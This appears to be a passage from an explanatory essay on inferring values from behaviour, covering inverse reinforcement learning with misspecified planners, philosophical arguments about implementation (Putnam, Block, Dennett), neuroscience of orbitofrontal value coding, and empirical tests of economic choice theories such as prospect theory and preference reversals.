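| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

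The method in the last row made the best predictions but inferred almost worthless rewards, roughly as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. It could not determine from the data whether the agent was maximising a reward or minimising its negative. To fix this, Shah and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then let it adjust to the observed behaviour. This mild version of the optimality assumption raised the reward collected from 2.6% to 86.4%.

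The strict assumption of optimality did surprisingly well with biased agents that made no random slips. It led to between 83% and 88% of the possible reward, about the same as for the optimal agent. Shah and colleagues suggest that these agents usually reached the best square in the end, and knowing that square is enough to do well. The assumption failed badly when the agent made random slips, collecting only 8.5% of the possible reward for an unbiased agent that followed Boltzmann choice. People might not resemble these agents, since many human biases keep them from ever reaching what they want.

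Learning the planner also introduced error, because the researchers used a neural network that could only approximate planning. For the optimal agent, this network led to about 87% of the possible reward, compared with 98% for an exact planner. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the planners available in 2019.

Mathematical results on how a wrong planner affects the inferred reward are mixed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that deliberately chosen small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that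 one of these assumptions is hard to interpret and that another, that a single reward function fits the data best, is usually false. They find that the standard planners tolerate some kinds of error but are very sensitive to others. Even a mild error about how the world responds to actions, or about how much the agent discounts the future, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

A small error about how an agent discounts the future can cause a large error about what it wants. Suppose the woman multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each day she has to wait for it. She is indifferent between a slice of cake now, worth 1, and a small health benefit every day forever, starting today. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), each day's benefit must be worth 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, that is 0.01 slices of cake. An observer who assumed that γ was 0.999 would estimate 0.001 slices, a tenth of the true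 value, although his estimate of γ was wrong by less than 1%.

Other errors are harmless. Under Boltzmann choice, the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the rewards. If the woman's β is 5 and she prefers tea to coffee by 0.4, an observer who assumes that β is 10 will infer a preference of 0.2. This halves all her rewards but keeps their order and proportions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a special case of a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward close to her real one. It proves that in such cases the learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does.

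The method may not reveal that the planner is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward remains well defined in such cases but may not be the agent's own. A researcher would still get a definite number for how much the woman wants cake, but it could be wrong.

Skalse and Abate also find that when several reward functions fit the same behavior under a standard planner, the choice between them doesn't matter if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. The choice may matter in other environments. If the café serves only hot tea, a woman who wants warmth and a woman who wants the taste will make the same choices until the café introduces iced tea. Watching someone in varied environments can help tell such motives apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)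 cites a 2022 proof that the learned reward will transfer if the environments differ in the right way. But this kind of guarantee assumes that the researcher knows the planner.

### Evidence that passive observation leaves out

If two accounts of the woman predict exactly the same observations, more of those observations can't show which account is true. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this. Suppose she would prefer the host to serve cake if one account is true and to hide it if the other is. A procedure that uses only her past behaviour has the same probability of recommending "serve" under both accounts, and likewise for "hide". The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so under at least one account the procedure is wrong at least half the time. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions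 on the possible accounts can show which is true. For example, the friend could ask her whether she regretted the cake.

The kind of restriction determines how much he can learn. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies choices between two options using a formula that, for cake and fruit, becomes

log-odds of choosing cake = default + attention × (value of cake − value of fruit).

The default is a habit that operates regardless of value. If the woman chooses cake nine times out of ten, the log-odds are about 2.2. She might value cake 2.2 more than fruit, with an attention of 1 and no default. She might also value fruit 1 more than cake, with the same attention and a default of 3.2 towards cake. If the default can be anything, any values fit her choices. If the friend assumes there is no default, he can tell that she values cake more but not by how much, since a difference of 0.22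 with an attention of 10 gives the same odds.

Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about what an agent wants than decisions made with certainty. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be how bad it is to treat someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* how bad it is to fail to treat someone who is. An optimal doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. If her threshold is 20%, she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, every optimal doctor would make the same decisions, whatever her value of *c*.

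Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions an observer needs. To find *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ of being right, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (*p*ε)

decisions, where *p* is the density of patients whose probability lies near the threshold. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

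The method still works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best decisions she can from those. If the observer knows which data she uses, the same formula applies, with the probability of a heart attack replaced by a similar quantity based on those data. If he doesn't know, the method requires a further technical condition, and the number of decisions he must observe grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

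However, Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are *nearly* as good as the best ones, several values of *c* remain possible, even with unlimited data. This assumption specifies roughly how well an agent does but not how she goes wrong. The friend can learn more about the woman's values from knowing that she finds it hard to refuse a host than from knowing that she acts on her values 26 times out of 30.

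A person's mistakes can reveal what she wants if the observer knows how she tends to err. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards, one larger than the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows she is too optimistic can learn which reward she wants.

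Most of this work treats the agent's policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes. If the woman drank coffee for her first week at the café and tea after that, the early orders may show only that she hadn't tried the tea yet.

An observer can also learn how someone goes wrong by watching her pursue a goal he already knows. Shah and colleagues' most successful method did this, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such examples to train a model that infers rewards directly from behaviour. The friend could offer the woman £20 to refuse cake for a whole evening and see how often she fails. But he would have to assume that she wants the £20, and that she resists cake for money much as she does for her health.

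## Looking inside the system for evidence of values

The woman's behaviour fits several accounts of what she wants, so the friend might hope to settle the matter by looking at her brain. He would first have to know what a want looks like in a brain. Files on a computer are a helpful comparison, because they also belong to a coarse description of a physical system, and people find them easily.

### Values compared with files

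A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Is my result wrong* compares a person's values to the filenames on a hard disk. Someone simulating a computer from quantum physics can predict it without thinking about files, but for a quick, approximate prediction it is better to think in terms of files and folders than to simulate every transistor. The commenter thinks values help in the same way with people, and also claims that replacing a few words in the proof that humans have no values gives a proof that computers have no files.

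Armstrong and Mindermann proved only that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's values. The parallel claim, that the physical state of a disk doesn't determine its files, is also true. For example, if part of a disk holds the bits 01010100, they stand for the letter T in ASCII, a standard code for English text. But a program that flips the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth bits before decoding them gets 01000011, which is C. Some set of flips can turn the contents of any disk into any text of the same length.

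Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem here either. One explanation of the bits is that someone saved a letter in the usual format. Another is that she saved a blank page and the computer writes these bits whatever she saves. The second explanation is at most a few instructions longer than the shortest one that fits the bits.

People can tell that a computer has files because they have more to go on than the bits. The programs that save and open files are on the same computer, and a technician can check which bits they use and how. The comment suggests a rough rule that files are what you see when you click on the file viewer. This gives "file" a meaning, but it doesn't specify what counts as a click or how to translate a pattern of light into a file. The commenter considers the naive optimality assumption a similar rule, one that leaves "possible action" undefined.

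A value can be present in a system without showing in its behavior. When someone deletes a file, many computers remove only its entry from an index, so the file no longer appears in the viewer although a recovery program can still find its contents. Similarly, a woman may like hot chocolate for years without ever ordering it, because no café nearby sells it. A value also need not be stored in one place. A file's contents may be scattered across the disk, and likewise, being unable to point to where a want is stored in a brain is not a good reason to doubt that the want exists.

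Unlike values, files have a designer and a written specification. Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, which lets a technician tell damage from content because it no longer matches if a bit changes by accident. There is no specification for separating the woman's values from her mistakes. A technician can also check a file against a second copy. The nearest equivalent for her values is to ask her, but she interprets her own behaviour with much the same assumptions as her friends do.

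However, a specification doesn't identify every kind of mistake. If someone writes a letter asking for "a cup of tae", the checksum still matches, and "tae" is an error only because the writer meant "tea". When she eats cake at parties, her mistake is more like the misspelling than the damaged bit.

Someone who replied to the comment liked the analogy but advised against relying on it too heavily, which seems right. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who infers from the theorem that values are unreal, but it doesn't supply the premises the theorem requires. It does suggest looking in a brain for a part that represents how good each option is, and another part that reads this and acts on it.

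### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

An older dispute concerns whether people can read anything they like into a physical system. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. A *finite-state automaton* is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, and he argues that a rock does the same:

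1. The rock is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and let *s*₁ to *s*₇ be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each.
3. Define A as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and B as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

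John Searle similarly held that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. *Computation, implementation, cognition* explains why this worries people who think the right computational organisation is enough for a mind. If both they and Putnam are right, a rock has a mind, and each human brain has infinitely many. If we read A as "wants tea" and B as "wants coffee", the rock's preference changes every minute.

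Putnam's A and B are macro-variables, but they are useless because he can say which physical states belong to A only after following the rock for seven minutes. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* observes that a list of whole numbers could "implement" any program in this way, with one number for each step, but the mapping would merely list the steps. Chalmers doesn't make this objection, since he doubts that there is an objective difference between natural and unnatural groupings of states. Comparing description lengths doesn't require such a difference. Putnam's grouping needs a new entry for every minute, so it never becomes shorter than a plain record of As and Bs.

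Chalmers objects instead that Putnam considers only what the rock actually did. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is neither A nor B. An automaton may also have rules for states that never come up, such as "C leads to D", and nothing about the rock corresponds to these. Chalmers requires the mapping to hold for every transition in the automaton, including those that don't occur.

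Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, which reliably runs through a fixed sequence of states, and a *dial*, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can represent a different starting state of the automaton, and as the clock advances, the object's later states can represent the states that follow. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it couldn't have responded differently to different events.

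Adding inputs excludes the rock, but not every strange case. One machine might print zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and records its inputs, it meets all of Chalmers's conditions for implementing the second. Each possible series of inputs puts it in a different physical state, which he can map to whatever state the second machine would be in. He finds this counterintuitive, so he proposes describing minds by automata whose states have many components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must be able to vary independently.

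Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. It holds that, for a limited period, every open system goes through the states of a given program running on a given input. Bishop thinks this is enough to challenge the view that running the program produces experience. It seems odd that what someone feels now would depend on transitions that never happen. The argument has much less force against values, because the claim that the woman prefers tea to coffee is already a claim about what she would choose on mornings when the menu or the weather is different.

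### How far these requirements narrow the choice of values

Chalmers's requirement about unrealised cases rules out the claim that a rock wants tea, but not any of the four accounts of the woman who eats cake at parties, because they all agree about what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise.

Requiring separate parts is more demanding. If she wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in, one part of her brain might represent how good each option is, and another might turn this into action. Changing the first part should then change her behaviour in the way the planner predicts. For each degenerate account, the friend can ask whether her brain could have the kind of parts it describes.

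The indifferent planner does the same thing whatever the rewards are. Any part of her that has no influence on what she eats could therefore play the role of the reward function, even her fingernails. To exclude this account, the friend has to add that wants must make a difference to behaviour. (Chalmers considers a condition of causal relevance for automata too, but isn't sure that it would work.)

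If she were a greedy planner rewarded for whatever she does, her brain would need one part that stores the right response to each situation and another that carries it out. A brain could be built like that. If the friend found such a store, he would learn that she eats by habit, and the mechanical description would be better.

The last degenerate account reverses the signs of both parts, and no examination of her brain can exclude it. Suppose certain neurons fire more the more she wants an option, and the rest of her brain selects the option with the most firing. Someone could instead say that the firing measures how much she *dislikes* each option, and that the rest of her brain selects what she dislikes most. Both accounts imply the same result for every possible recording and intervention, because they attach different names to the same mechanism. So even with complete access to her brain,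 the friend still needs the optimality assumption, that she mostly does what serves her values, to reject the second account.

### The lookup table and the marionette

Some philosophers think a system could behave exactly like a person and still want nothing, if its internal workings were of the wrong kind. Ned Block's example, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is a machine that stores every sensible conversation possible in an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass as human for the hour, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking.

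In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human-looking body with no brain, controlled by radio signals from a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast set of instructions for what a typical person would do after any given history of stimulation. The body acts as though it wants things, but nothing inside it corresponds to wanting.

These cases especially threaten Dennett's view. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains that for Dennett, describing something by its beliefs and desires implies almost nothing about how it works. Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a quite different method of computation. Dennett holds that Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions as well as Ruth's.

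The advantage of this view is that discoveries about the brain can't show that nobody wants anything. If wanting tea were a particular physical state, and tea drinkers turned out to share no such state, we would seem forced to conclude there is no such thing as wanting tea. The same would follow if wanting tea were a particular program and tea drinkers turned out to run different ones.

However, Sally may take longer than Mary to respond and may make different errors. These differences hardly matter for predicting ordinary actions. But the friend uses errors to distinguish what the woman wants from how well she pursues it, so Sally is a poor guide to Mary for that purpose.

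Dennett has dismissed machines like Block's as physically impossible, because the number of possible conversations grows far too quickly. The café, for example, has 1,023 possible menus each morning. If the woman's order could depend on every menu she had seen, a table of her orders for the thirtieth morning alone would need 1,023³⁰ entries. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

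Block accepted that his machine might be impossible to build, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, so he needed only a conceivable case. Dennett's reply is more relevant to predicting real systems. If no lookup table could be large enough, a system that behaves sensibly across a huge variety of situations must contain something more compact that generates the behaviour.

Some tables can be small, though. If the woman's order depends only on today's menu, a table of 1,023 entries is enough, and it would fit on any phone. The phone could then place every order she would place, until the café introduced an eleventh drink. An engineer who looked inside the phone could predict this failure, but someone who had only watched it order might not. Internal evidence can therefore improve predictions even if Dennett is right that statements about wants are not claims about what is inside the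 system.

The marionette also raises the question of which system has the wants. A defender of Dennett can answer that the body and the Martian computer form one system whose controls are far from its limbs. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), his brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio, and he still seems to have wants, so distance isn't what makes the marionette troubling. If the computer works from a stored list, the case is the same as Block's and has the same problem of size. If living Martians choose the movements, the wants are theirs, and predictions based on the character they are playing will fail once they no longer want to play it.

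### Neurons that track the value of juice

Neuroscientists have found something like the first of the two parts the friend was looking for. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw offers of two juices in different amounts and chose one by moving its eyes.

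Suppose a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B. If one drop of B counts as one unit of value, one drop of A is worth three units. The monkey's typical choices, and the values involved, would be as follows.

| Offer | Usual choice | Value of A offered | Value of B offered | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
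| 1 drop of A or 5 of B | B | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 drops of A or 5 of B | A | 6 | 5 | 6 |

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* summarises three groups of neurons identified in studies of this kind. The activity of *offer value* cells follows the value of one juice on offer, as in the third or fourth column. The activity of *chosen value* cells follows the value of the juice the monkey picks, as in the last column, and *chosen juice* cells show which juice that is. The first group could supply the inputs to a decision, and the other two reflect its result. A chosen value cell responds about equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, so its response doesn't just depend on the amount of liquid.

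Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that the cells' activity didn't depend on which side each juice appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes. The same signal went with different movements, which is some evidence against a purely mechanical rule such as "look left when this pattern appears". Later results are more mixed. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes recordings from 786 neurons in two monkeys, in a task where the effort of choosing also varied. The location of the offers again made little difference, but while some cells followed the value of a particular juice, others followed the value of the option that took more effort, or of the one that took less. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found the same three groups of cells in mice, but their activity depended on where the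 juices were.

A cell's firing rate also doesn't correspond to a fixed value. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that offer value cells adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a cell fires between 5 and 25 times a second. If the offers range from 0 to 4 units, firing 15 times a second represents 2 units. If they range from 0 to 10, the same rate represents 5. Yet changing the range doesn't change which juice the monkeys prefer, so other parts of the circuit must correct for the adjustment. Anyone reading values from these cells therefore has to know the range as well as the firing rate.

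### Changing the signals

Cells' activity could track value without influencing choices, as a barometer tracks the weather. To test whether the cells do influence choices, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, electrically stimulated monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020). When they applied a strong current while one of two successive offers was on the screen, the monkeys tended to choose the other.

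A weaker current allowed a more precise test. If stimulation adds two spikes a second to the cell described above, that adds 0.4 units of value when offers range up to 4, but 1 unit when they range up to 10. A current that affects the cells for both juices equally should therefore push choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. Ballesta and colleagues found this bias. It is good evidence that the brain uses the signals as values, since it is hard to see why a general disturbance would favour the juice with the wider range.

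Other experiments have tried to separate the values from the process that compares them. A simple formula for the probability of choosing B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*b* − ρ*a*))),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of drops of each juice, ρ is how many drops of B are worth one of A, and β is how consistently the monkey chooses the better offer. This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with ρ describing the reward function and β the planner.

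If ρ is 3 and β is 1, the monkey takes five drops of B over one of A with probability 0.88. Either raising ρ to 4 or halving β lowers this to 0.73. But when the offer is two drops of B against one of A, the probability of choosing B is 0.12 after the first change and 0.38 after the second. A researcher can therefore tell the two changes apart by testing a range of offers, if the formula is roughly right.

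*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values* reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without altering the offer values. Kuwabara and colleagues used light to switch off the corresponding region in mice, and the effect was less selective. The relative value of the juices changed erratically, and choices became more variable. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) recorded a possible basis for the comparison in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*. When monkeys saw two options one after the other, many neurons responded to the second according to the difference in value between the two options.

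The evidence from rodents is mixed. Matthew Gardner and colleagues reported in 2017 that switching off a similar region in rats left their choices between foods intact. Kuwabara and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts, which might come from differences in species, brain region or task.

### What the recordings still assume

The interpretation of the recordings depends partly on behaviour. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes how researchers infer relative values from an animal's choices and then use those values to interpret its neurons. The 3 in the juice example comes from what the monkey chose, so finding cells that follow it can't confirm that choices reveal values. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad partly addressed this by estimating the relative value from firing rates, and the result agreed with the estimate from choices. This shows that the cells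 and the choices reflect the same quantity, but it doesn't settle whether to call that quantity what the monkey wants.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that the brain contains such a quantity. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), they argue that an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, without scoring its options on a common scale. Cells involved in this might fire more for options the animal chooses more readily, and so appear to follow value. If Hayden and Niv are right, an accurate description of the monkey's values would still describe its behaviour, but no separate part of its brain would correspond to a reward function.

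Some evidence favors the view that the brain compares options on a common scale of value over the view that it relies on a set of learned responses. In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that cells responding to one juice did so in much the same way whichever other juice was offered with it, which is easier to explain if the brain values each juice separately. The effect of weak stimulation also fits a common scale better. But small amounts of two juices are a very small part of what an animal might care about, and a brain could use a common scale for drinks without using one for everything.

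Statistical tests can also detect value representations that aren't there. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein (2018) re-examined reports of neurons that represent the value of actions in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Standard tests also identified such neurons in recordings from unrelated experiments, because neural activity and learned values both drift slowly and can correlate by chance. The juice experiments are less vulnerable to this error because the offers changed from one trial to the next.

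Even a reliable value signal might not measure what the friend cares about. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to conscious pleasure. Researchers measure it by, for example, how much people will pay for food in an auction. If the friend recorded from the woman's brain at a party and found a strong signal for the cake, he would have some evidence that she wasn't reaching for it out of habit. But a craving she would rather not have could produce the same signal as a taste she is happy to have, and he would still need a normative assumption to decide whether the craving counts as one of her values.

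## Testing value-based predictions against behaviour

Whatever the friend concludes about the woman's brain, he can test his description by predicting her orders and counting his mistakes. But he can't judge the description from the count alone. If he is right on eight mornings out of ten, his description may be no better than always guessing "tea". It may also be as good as any description could be, if the other orders depend on things that nobody in the café could know. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55% accuracy is remarkable for predicting whether a stock will rise but very poor for predicting the Earth's movements.

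### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues compare a theory's error with two other errors on the same data. One is the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random. The other is the *irreducible error*, which remains even for the best possible rule that uses the same information. A theory's *completeness* is

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − irreducible error).

A theory scores 0% if it does no better than the naive rule, and 100% if no rule with the same information could beat it. Suppose guessing among three drinks is wrong 67% of the time, the friend's predictions are wrong 20% of the time, and the best possible rule based on the weather and the menu is wrong 15% of the time. His description is then (67 − 20)/(67 − 15), or about 90%, complete.

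Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the irreducible error with a lookup table that records how people responded in each situation and predicts the same response next time. They build the table from nine tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every tenth. The method works only if each situation occurs many times.

One test uses 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. The students considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible payments, and stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each lottery. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual answers.

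| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment of the lottery (naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58) = 95%. Prospect theory's error is still large, mainly because the students disagreed about the same lotteries, while each rule in the table makes a single prediction per lottery for all students.

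The naive rule already describes people by their values, since it predicts the choices of someone who wants money and judges every lottery by its average payment. Expected utility theory assumes the same perfect planner but allows the value of money not to be proportional to the amount, by replacing a payment *z* with *z*^α. The best-fitting α was 0.98, which makes value almost proportional to the amount, so the theory predicted little better than the naive rule.

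Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, uses separate curves for gains and losses and also distorts the probabilities. It replaces a probability *p* with

*w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ).

With the fitted values, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5% chance counts as about 10%, a 50% chance as 33%, and a 95% chance as 70%. The theory therefore predicts that people will value a 50% chance of winning 20, and otherwise nothing, at about 7 instead of 10. The curves for money itself are again nearly straight, so most of the improvement must come from how people handle probabilities. In the terms used for the woman in the café, the planner changed while the reward function stayed almost the same. The assumption that the students wanted money, which had predicted their answers badly with a perfect planner, predicted them very well with a realistic one.

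Prospect theory has four adjustable parameters, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave open whether it did well because it describes people accurately or because it could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with *restrictiveness*, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) suggests another check. *Fitted* completeness scores a theory using the parameters that best fit the data, while *probabilistic* completeness takes account of everything the theory allowed. If the friend says only that the woman has a favourite drink and orders it, he can fill in "tea" after reading her orders and get the same fitted score as someone who said "tea" at the start. He gets a lower probabilistic score because his theory also allowed coffee and water.

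Completeness also depends on what information the predictor has. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and predicted each group separately, the lookup table's error fell to 55.45, although on a somewhat different set of answers. Similarly, a complete theory based on the weather and the menu could predict the woman's orders less accurately than an incomplete theory that takes into account how she slept.

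### When the best action is clear

Fudenberg and colleagues also tested predictions of how people play unfamiliar games against a stranger. Each player chose one of three actions, and the payoffs depended on both choices. The theory they tested allows players to differ in how many steps ahead they reason. But for every game in the data, it made the same prediction as a much simpler rule, that players take the action with the highest average payoff if the opponent chooses at random. This rule combines the optimality assumption with a crude belief about the opponent.

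| Games | Guessing wrong | Rule wrong | Lookup table wrong | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action always worse than another | 66% | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| Predicted action best by a wide margin | 66% | 28% | 27% | 97% |

A wide margin here means at least a quarter of the highest payoff the player could get. In games with such a margin, the rule captured nearly everything that was predictable, but in the broader group it missed about a third of it. Boltzmann choice implies a similar pattern, because it makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose. The friend can therefore be more confident that the woman will avoid a drink she hates than that she will choose tea over a coffee she likes almost as much.

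In another test, people typed strings of eight imaginary coin tosses and were paid only if a computer couldn't confidently tell that a human had produced them. They presumably wanted their strings to resemble a fair coin's. A perfect planner with that goal would make heads and tails equally likely on every toss. The naive rule already predicted this, so knowing the goal added nothing to completeness. Only people's mistakes, such as switching too often after a run of heads, made the last toss predictable. The best existing theory of these mistakes was 14% complete, and even the lookup table reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.2441.

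### Thousands of gambles

A set of fifty lotteries might not include the situations in which a theory fails. Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They trained neural networks to predict which of two gambles people would choose. With enough data, networks that could use information about both gambles together predicted better than networks that had to value each gamble independently.

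This counts against the simplest value-based theories, in which a gamble's value doesn't depend on what else is available. But a theory that ignores such effects can still predict a good deal. On the data from this experiment, *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports 82.33% accuracy for a neural network version of prospect theory. An automated search for short formulas found a version of prospect theory that did slightly better, at 82.4%. The best formula from the search, which was only a little longer, values gambles much as prospect theory does but then gives weight to the advantages each gamble has over the other.

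More flexible models also tend to need more data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), by much the same team, describes more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems and argues that ordinary machine learning needs very large samples because people's choices are noisy. To reduce that need, the team trained a network on choices simulated from a psychological theory before showing it real ones, much as Shah and colleagues began with an optimal planner and then let it adjust. But *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes that in one prediction competition, fairly generic machine learning beat psychological theories after training on only 210 pairs of gambles.

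The broadest test so far is of Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did.

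Binz and colleagues also presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms and could be trained on any behavioural data, including data that people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could pass the same test if researchers compare only their outputs.

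These objections seem right about explanation, but they don't affect Centaur's use as a benchmark. When situations are too varied for a lookup table, Centaur's accuracy gives a minimum for how much of the behaviour is predictable, and we can compare a value-based theory with that minimum. But Centaur can't replace such a theory. It might correctly predict that the woman will eat the cake at a party, but a host deciding whether to serve it would still not know whether she wants to eat it.

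For simple lotteries, flexible models add very little to a value-based theory with a realistic planner. They add more when the choices are more varied, at least partly because the options affect one another.

### Preference reversals and arbitrary anchors

Sometimes no fixed set of values predicts what people do, even approximately. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

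- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost equal average payments, about $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. If a person's choice and price both came from one ranking, the choice would imply that she valued the safer bet more, and the price would imply the opposite. Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

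*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) mentions a similar reversal in judgements of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while people who compared them side by side preferred the second.

Their own experiments concern prices. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random draw determined which of the two answers counted, so either could lead to a real purchase.

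| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

Students with high numbers offered more than three times as much as students with low ones. Yet both groups offered 74% as much for the average wine as for the rare one, and over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Someone who knew one student's price for the average wine could have predicted her price for the rare one fairly well, but no one could have predicted either price from her taste in wine alone.

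Experience didn't remove the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents demanded about 40. The gap hadn't closed after nine rounds. In an auction, the bids within each group converged, but the price they converged towards depended on the group's starting number.

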